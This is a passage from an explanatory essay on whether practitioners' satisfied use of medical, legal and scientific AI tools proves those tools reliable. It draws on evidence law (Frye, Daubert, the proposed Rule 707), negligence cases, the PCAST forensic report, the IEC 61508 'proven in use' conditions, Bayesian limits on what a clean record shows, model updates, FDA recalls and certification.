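| With explanations | 86% | 78% |

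A vendor could honestly report that reliance had grown after it added explanations, although nobody was making better decisions.

*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can make clinicians working with AI more accurate. That may be true for some tasks, but in Jabbour's study of respiratory failure, showing clinicians which parts of an X-ray a biased model had used did little to help them. The researchers in the pneumonia project were looking for faults in a whole model and could take their time, while a clinician usually has to decide about one patient, often in a hurry.

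### When one kind of evidence should outweigh the other

Whether years of satisfied use outweigh a mechanistic warning depends on how reliably users catch errors. In the earlier example, 500 uses without a noticed error favoured a good tool over a bad one by about 15,000 to 1 for a user who catches every error, but by only 1.2 to 1 for a user who catches one in fifty. If an inspection then finds a warning sign that is three times as common in bad tools as in good ones, the odds fall to 5,000 to 1 for the first user, who still needn't worry much, and to 0.4 to 1 for the second, who should now think the tool is more likely to be bad.

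Even a carefully checked record applies only to the conditions it covers. Suppose a hospital's dosing tool has calculated 10,000 doses correctly, but only ten were for newborns, and someone discovers that it uses a formula meant for adults on newborns. Ten correct doses are far too few to outweigh that discovery. The hospital should stop using the tool for newborns immediately but can reasonably keep using it for adults.

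A mechanistic finding should also outweigh practitioner reliance when current practice hides the fault. While doctors keep sending asthma patients to intensive care, even widespread satisfaction among users would not be evidence that the pneumonia model can safely decide whom to send home.

A system's track record should outweigh concerns about how it works when someone has checked its results in the relevant conditions and the concerns are vague. If nobody can explain how a system works, there is reason to test it more carefully, but nobody has found a fault. If a diagnostic tool has done well in good trials on similar patients, a hospital that rejects it for one that is easier to interpret but less accurate may miss diagnoses for no benefit.

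Bad results should also outweigh a reassuring mechanism, as they did with beta-carotene. If pharmacists keep finding wrong doses in a chatbot's answers, doctors should judge it by those errors, even if it has sensible features for preeclampsia.

People can often test the cases that a mechanistic finding casts doubt on. Researchers who have read the asthma rule can look for asthma patients who did not go to intensive care and see how many died. If one pneumonia patient in a hundred fits that description, a random sample of 1,000 records would contain only about ten, but researchers who know what to look for can search a much larger set and find several hundred. They would still have to allow for severity, because doctors probably kept the milder cases out of intensive care.

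## Conditions under which courts, engineers and regulators accept use as proof

Courts, engineers and regulators sometimes accept people's satisfied use of something as proof that it works, but they attach conditions. Many of these conditions concern whether anyone would have found out if it had failed.

### Scientific evidence in court

In the early 1920s James Frye, on trial for murder in Washington, wanted an expert to testify about a lie detector test he had taken, which looked for signs of deception in his blood pressure. The trial judge refused, and the D.C. Circuit agreed in *Frye v. United States* (1923). It held that a technique must have "gained general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs", as quoted in LSU Law's *The Frye Rule*. The judges took that field to be "physiological and psychological authorities", who had not yet accepted the test.

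The judges looked for general acceptance among people who studied the body and mind, rather than among people who operated lie detectors. An operator who sees a suspect fail the test and then confess may be convinced that it works, but will seldom hear about the liars who passed. The choice of field matters just as much for AI. Any popular medical chatbot will pass if the field is the doctors who use it. The dispute over OpenEvidence suggests that these chatbots are still some way from general acceptance among researchers who test medical AI.

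The Supreme Court replaced the Frye test in federal courts with *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), though several states, including New York and Illinois, still use a version of it. Two families blamed a drug for morning sickness for their children's birth defects, and lower courts had rejected their experts' methods as not generally accepted. The Supreme Court told judges to consider several things: whether anyone has tested the method, whether other scientists have reviewed it, its known or potential error rate, and whether there are standards for applying it. General acceptance still counts, but only as one factor among these. (The families lost anyway, because the appeal court excluded the experts again under the new test.)

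In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the Court added that acceptance within a field doesn't help show that a method is reliable if the field itself is unreliable, citing astrology as an example. Astrologers may agree on how to read a horoscope, and many have used the same methods throughout their careers.

### Firearms examiners

The US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology examined methods that police laboratories had used for decades. In *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), it concluded that neither experience nor good professional practices, such as certification programmes and codes of ethics, can substitute for evidence of a method's accuracy.

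One of these methods was firearms analysis, in which an examiner compares the marks on bullets or cartridge cases to decide whether they came from the same gun. PCAST pointed out that examiners seldom learn from their casework whether a match was correct. An examiner who has declared 1,000 matches may not know whether all of them were correct or 30 were wrong. A conviction doesn't show that the match was correct, since the jury may have convicted because of it.

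PCAST therefore wanted studies in which the researchers knew the right answers and the examiners didn't. It found only one with a suitable design, in which 218 examiners compared cartridge cases for the Ames Laboratory. In 2,178 comparisons of cases from different guns, they wrongly declared a match 22 times and called 735 inconclusive. That is one error in 66 definite answers, or one in 99 comparisons if the inconclusive ones are included. Five of the examiners made 20 of the 22 errors, so the average is a poor guide to how far to trust a particular examiner.

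PCAST thought one study wasn't enough. The Justice Department disputed parts of the report, and judges have mostly continued to admit firearms evidence, sometimes limiting how certain an examiner may claim to be. Monson and colleagues (2023) later tested 173 examiners. When the samples came from different guns, the examiners wrongly declared a match in about 0.7% of bullet comparisons and 0.9% of cartridge case comparisons. So their confidence in their method may have been largely justified, but they couldn't have known that from their casework.

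### Proposed Rule 707

US federal judges already apply Rule 702, the rule on expert testimony that now reflects *Daubert*, to AI tools that an expert witness relies on. AI output that reaches a jury without an expert is harder to handle. The *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), written by the judge who chairs the committee, gives the example of a witness who ran a facial recognition program but has no idea how it works. In August 2025 the committee published a proposed Rule 707, which would hold such "machine-generated" evidence to the same standards as an expert's opinion. It then held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026).

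Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad, and a few thought there was no problem to solve yet. The American Civil Liberties Union was among those who said that prosecutors and others were already presenting AI output without experts. On 7 May 2026 the committee revised the text but decided not to move it forward for now.

The revised draft covers only AI. It would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests and objective studies that show a low error rate. A draft note tells judges what they will usually need to consider:

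- whether the training data represent the people in the case
- whether someone has validated the system in similar enough circumstances
- what records the system keeps, and whether others can reproduce or audit the output
- whether people independent of the developer have evaluated it
- whether the opposing side has enough information about how it works

The list, which is not exhaustive, doesn't include the number of people who use the system. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, judges should usually exclude that result. The side offering it can overcome this by having an expert explain how developers trained the system and by showing, for example through validation studies, that its error rate is low. This is close to Durán's view that good enough outside evidence can justify belief in an opaque algorithm.

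Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 is not in force and may never be. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that it was more than three years away at the earliest. The committee met again in Boston on 15 October, but *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes only the session on deepfakes, which a separate draft covers. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI project.

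The law professor Jeffrey Bellin would instead extend the definition of hearsay to AI, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026). Witnesses generally can't testify about what another person told them, because that is hearsay. Under Bellin's proposal, a police officer also couldn't simply testify that ChatGPT had identified the culprit. Furman's report expresses scepticism about using hearsay law for this, because its remedy is to cross-examine the person who made the statement, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

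Bellin's proposal might let professional use count as evidence again, because one exception to the hearsay rule treats reliance as a reason for trust. Rule 803(17) admits market prices, directories and similar compilations if the public or people in a particular occupation generally rely on them. The reasoning is that compilers have a motive to be accurate because people would stop using an inaccurate list. OpenEvidence makes the same argument about its product. But a trader who relies on a wrong price will probably lose money and notice the error, whereas a doctor may never learn that an answer was wrong. A stock price is also a simple fact that others can look up, unlike advice on which drug suits a particular patient.

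### Common practice and negligence

Negligence law deals with a related question, whether people took reasonable care if they did what everyone else in their trade was doing.

In March 1928, a gale off the US east coast sank two coal barges being towed by the tugs *T.J. Hooper* and *Montrose*. Neither tug had a working radio, so their captains missed the forecasts that had persuaded other captains to take shelter. Only one tug company routinely provided radios, but in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand still found the tugs' owners liable. He thought that common practice is usually prudent, but that a whole trade can be too slow to adopt a useful device, and that courts must have the final say on what care requires.

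The owners had failed to adopt something new, so the closest medical parallel is a hospital that refuses a system like the one in the Swedish mammography trial because few other hospitals have it. But common practice can presumably be too quick as well as too slow, so a hospital that buys an untested tool can't fully defend itself by pointing to all the others that bought it.

English courts have given professionals more protection. In 1954 John Bolam suffered serious hip fractures during electroconvulsive therapy, which causes a seizure. His doctor gave him no muscle relaxant and didn't have staff restrain him, and doctors disagreed about whether either precaution was wise. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), the jury found for the hospital after the judge told them that a doctor isn't negligent if a responsible body of doctors accepts the practice as proper, even if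 other doctors don't.

The House of Lords limited this rule in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997). A two-year-old boy had suffered brain damage after his breathing failed in hospital, and experts disagreed about whether a competent doctor would have put a tube into his airway beforehand. The Lords held that judges don't have to accept an expert opinion just because respectable doctors share it. The experts need to have weighed the risks and benefits and reached a defensible conclusion. The Lords expected judges to reject professional opinion on this ground only rarely, and did not reject it here, so the boy's family lost.

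The leading judgment in *Bolitho* cited *Edward Wong Finance v Johnson Stokes & Master* (1984), in which common practice failed as a defence. Solicitors in Hong Kong routinely completed property sales by handing over their client's money in return for the other solicitor's promise to send the documents later. This had presumably worked almost every time before one solicitor took the money and disappeared. The Privy Council found the lender's solicitors negligent, although nearly all their colleagues worked the same way, because the risk was obvious and they could easily have avoided it. A lawyer who files AI-drafted citations without looking them up is in a similar position, however many colleagues do the same.

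These cases are about fault, so they provide only indirect evidence about reliability. A court could find that a doctor reasonably relied on a tool that later turned out to be unreliable, so clearing the doctor would not establish that the tool is reliable.

### Proven in use

Engineers have the most explicit rules for treating a history of use as proof. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics and software, lets them count a component as proven in use if its record shows that dangerous design faults are unlikely enough for the new purpose. In outline, the standard sets these conditions:

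- The component has a clearly restricted and specified function.
- The record is for the same configuration, including the software version.
- The earlier conditions of use were the same as the new ones or very similar, and engineers have analysed any differences.
- There are documents showing enough hours of operation, or enough occasions on which the component had to act.
- People had an effective way to detect and report failures during that time.

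The reuse of Ariane 4's guidance software on Ariane 5 would not have met the third condition.

The number of hours needed depends on the failure rate that the engineers have to show. At the lowest of the standard's four safety levels, a function that operates continuously must average less than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours. By the rule of three, 300,000 hours without a failure would support that with 95% confidence. One device would need 34 years to run that long, but a thousand devices running at once would need less than two weeks. At the highest level, the limit is one failure per 100 million hours, and the same thousand devices would need 34 years. Running many copies at once saves time only if they encounter a realistic variety of conditions.

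### How little a clean record proves about rare failures

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* whether a clean record could ever show that some software was as safe as people wanted. Aircraft makers, for example, aimed for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight.

Suppose a system fails at an unknown but constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour. The chance that it runs for $t$ hours without failing is $e^{-\lambda t}$. If someone begins with no idea which rates are more likely, then after $t$ hours without a failure, Bayes' rule gives their belief about $\lambda$ the density $t e^{-\lambda t}$. To find the chance that the system will run for another $s$ hours, we average over all the possible rates:

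$$P(\text{no failure in the next } s \text{ hours}) = \int_0^\infty t e^{-\lambda t}\, e^{-\lambda s}\, d\lambda = \frac{t}{t+s}$$

If $s$ equals $t$, the probability is one half. A system that has run for a year without failing therefore has only a 50% chance of lasting another year without a failure. It has a 91% chance of lasting about five more weeks, a tenth of the time it has already run. To have a 50% chance of running for another billion hours without a failure, it would first need to run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without one.

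Someone who already had good reasons to expect a very low failure rate would need less evidence from operation. But Littlewood and Strigini doubted that other evidence, such as a careful development process, was strong enough to make up the difference when the required failure rate was extremely low. They concluded that people should be wary of building systems whose safety depends on software being that dependable.

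The result is less discouraging for everyday errors, because nobody expects a legal or medical chatbot to make only one mistake in a billion answers. After 10,000 correct answers, the same formula (with answers in place of hours) gives a 99% chance that the next 100 will also be correct. The result matters for rare errors that could kill someone. If a hospital has used a tool for a year without such an error, and would have noticed one, the chance of at least one in the next year is still about 50%. That estimate would be too pessimistic if the hospital already had good evidence from tests, but a year without such an error can't justify much more optimism by itself.

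### When the model keeps changing

A chatbot that answers any medical question has no clearly restricted function, so it fails the first condition for being proven in use. A tool that only checks for drug interactions would be much more likely to meet it.

The condition about versions is also hard for most language models to meet, because their developers update them often. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, describes a doctor who enters the same symptoms and history for two patients, one before an update and one after, and gets two different diagnoses. The newer diagnosis may be worse, since adding training data sometimes makes a model less accurate. If two hospitals each update their copy of a system on their own patients' records, the copies can also start to give different results for the same case, so a good track record at one hospital is weaker evidence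 that the other's copy is reliable.

Suppose doctors at a hospital ask a chatbot 500 questions a week and nobody reports an error. If the company updates the model every three months, the hospital sees about 6,500 answers from each version. The upper bound on the error rate is then about 0.05% if staff would have reported every error, but 0.7% if they would have reported only 7% of them, as in the earlier example. With monthly updates, the second figure rises to 2%. A company that answers a million questions a day can gather plenty of evidence on a new version within days, so its main difficulty is finding the errors.

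The old version's record should still count for something, because an update usually leaves most of a model's behaviour unchanged. But that record can't include faults that the update introduced. If each monthly update has a 2% chance of introducing a serious fault, the chance of at least one within a year is about 22%.

Updates can also make users worse at judging a tool. People learn when to rely on a system, and Hatherley cites work by Bansal and colleagues in which updates disrupted this knowledge, so that people and AI together did much worse until the users adjusted. This can happen even when the update makes the model more accurate. Suppose the old version is right on 90% of cases and the new one on 93%. The new version might fix all of the old errors but make new ones on another 7% of cases. Users who had learned where the old version failed would then misjudge the new one on both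 sets of cases.

One remedy would be to freeze the model, as engineers often do with safety software. However, Hatherley points out that an unchanged model can become less accurate because the world around it changes. A hospital may replace its records software, or wealthier people may move into the area. If a celebrity announces that they have a rare disease, many more people may ask their doctors about it, and a model trained on earlier patients may perform poorly on them. Freezing the model ensures that its record comes from the version in use, but not that the record comes from current conditions. A hospital therefore has to keep checking the model's answers whether or not the company updates it.

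Developers could also try to make updates compatible, so that a new version stays right wherever the old one was, or tell users what has changed. Hatherley thinks these measures could help, but that each has significant limitations or risks.

### Medicines and medical devices

European drug regulators accept long use in place of new trials only if published research supports it. Under the EU's rules on well-established use, a company can get a medicine approved without running its own trials if doctors in the EU have used the active substance for at least ten years, its effectiveness is recognised and its safety is acceptable. The company has to support this with published research, including unfavourable results. Regulators also consider how much people have used the substance and how consistent the scientific assessments of it are.

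Traditional herbal medicines face easier terms. They can qualify after 30 years of use, normally including 15 in the EU, if they are not known to be harmful and their effects are plausible given long experience. But this route is open only to products that people can safely use without a doctor's supervision, so regulators accept weaker evidence when less is at stake. Relying on this weaker evidence can still be risky if harm takes a long time to appear, as it did with the Chinese herbs that contained aristolochic acid.

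In the United States, most AI-enabled medical devices reach the market because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) finds them substantially equivalent to a device already on sale, which often doesn't require a clinical study. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) covers the 950 devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them had been recalled, 182 times in total, most often because of errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Devices without reported clinical validation tended to have more recalls.

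This suggests the missing studies would have caught some of the faults, but the comparison was not randomised. Publicly traded companies made about half of the devices and accounted for more than 90% of the recalls. They may have released products too early, or sold more of them, which gives users more chances to find a fault. The recalls also show that use can expose faults fairly quickly, though only the ones somebody notices. We can't assume the 890 devices without a recall are reliable, since some may have had few users.

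In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comment on ways to measure how AI devices perform in real use, including how to detect a decline when patients, data or clinical practice change. It was not yet proposing new requirements. The FDA also lets companies submit a plan that describes the updates they intend to make to a device and how they will test each one. A company with an approved plan can make those updates without a new application. Because the company tests each new version, nobody has to assume that the old version's record still applies.

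Many tools that answer doctors' questions may fall outside these rules. Since 2016, US law has exempted some software that gives professionals recommendations, provided they can review the basis for each one and so needn't rely primarily on the software. The exemption makes sense only if doctors check the advice, so it would be odd for a company to use it and then cite doctors' heavy reliance on the product as proof that the product works.

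### Relying on certification

Few patients or clients could check any of these conditions themselves. Schmidt and Blatt (2026) argue in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* that most users of an AI system, and most people it affects, therefore have to rely on certifiers. These are institutions that assess systems against recognised standards and are themselves open to scrutiny by experts and the public.

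Schmidt and Blatt revise Durán and Formanek's reliabilism. They argue that the whole process by which a person forms a belief must be reliable, including how the person interprets the output. Their main example is a robot that maps radiation for the police. The map works for radiation from solid objects, but a contaminated laboratory may contain other sources. An officer who knows this can use the map safely, while one who doesn't may walk into danger. Certifiers should therefore assess the officer's training as well as the software. By the same reasoning, a specialist's success with a medical chatbot is weak evidence that it is safe for a new graduate.

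They also argue that the standard should rise with the moral stakes. A process that is right 95% of the time may be reliable enough for sorting articles but not for deciding whether a room is safe to enter. A hospital would need stronger evidence for a tool that recommends doses than for one that drafts letters. European regulators do roughly the same when they require stronger evidence for conventional medicines than for herbal ones.

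To do their job, certifiers need what Schmidt and Blatt call a construction model. It describes the system's main parts and how they interact, the problems its developers foresee in particular uses, and what they have done about those problems. Certifiers could combine it with other methods, such as clinical trials. Nobody has to explain every output, but companies do have to disclose more than many now do.

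Schmidt and Blatt want certifiers to assess whether a method works. This is consistent with PCAST's report, which said certification can't replace evidence of accuracy, because PCAST was objecting to certificates used in place of tests of whether a method works. Certification has failed when certifiers checked too little. The German company TÜV Rheinland certified the quality system of PIP, a French maker of breast implants, for years while PIP was secretly filling implants with cheap industrial silicone. Hundreds of thousands of women had received PIP's implants by the time French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010. Surgeons had also kept using the implants, so neither the certificate nor professional use had protected the patients.

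A certifier that tested AI tools properly would need to check most of the conditions in the table below. The entries are rough judgements about typical tools, and individual products may do better or worse.

| Condition | Clinical chatbots | Legal research tools | Scientific tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly restricted function (engineers) | No, doctors ask about almost anything | Partly | Yes for AlphaFold, no for general chatbots |
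| Same version, or new tests after each update (engineers, FDA) | Rarely | Rarely | Yes for software that researchers download and keep, rarely for chatbots |
| Evidence from similar conditions (engineers, draft Rule 707) | For some specialties and kinds of question | For some kinds of question | Yes for AlphaFold on single stable shapes, not for mutations |
| Recorded amount of use (engineers, drug regulators) | Yes, but mostly in company hands | Yes, but mostly in company hands | Often missing for downloaded software |
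| Users detect and report failures (engineers) | Seldom for omissions and plausible wrong advice | Often for invented cases, seldom for misread ones | Often where a laboratory can check the result |
| Measured error rate (*Daubert*, PCAST) | On some tasks, often for older versions | On some tasks, often for older versions | Yes for AlphaFold, uneven for other tools |
| Independent evaluation (draft Rule 707, certifiers) | Some, though companies can restrict access | Some, though not of every major product | Yes for AlphaFold through CASP, uneven for other tools |
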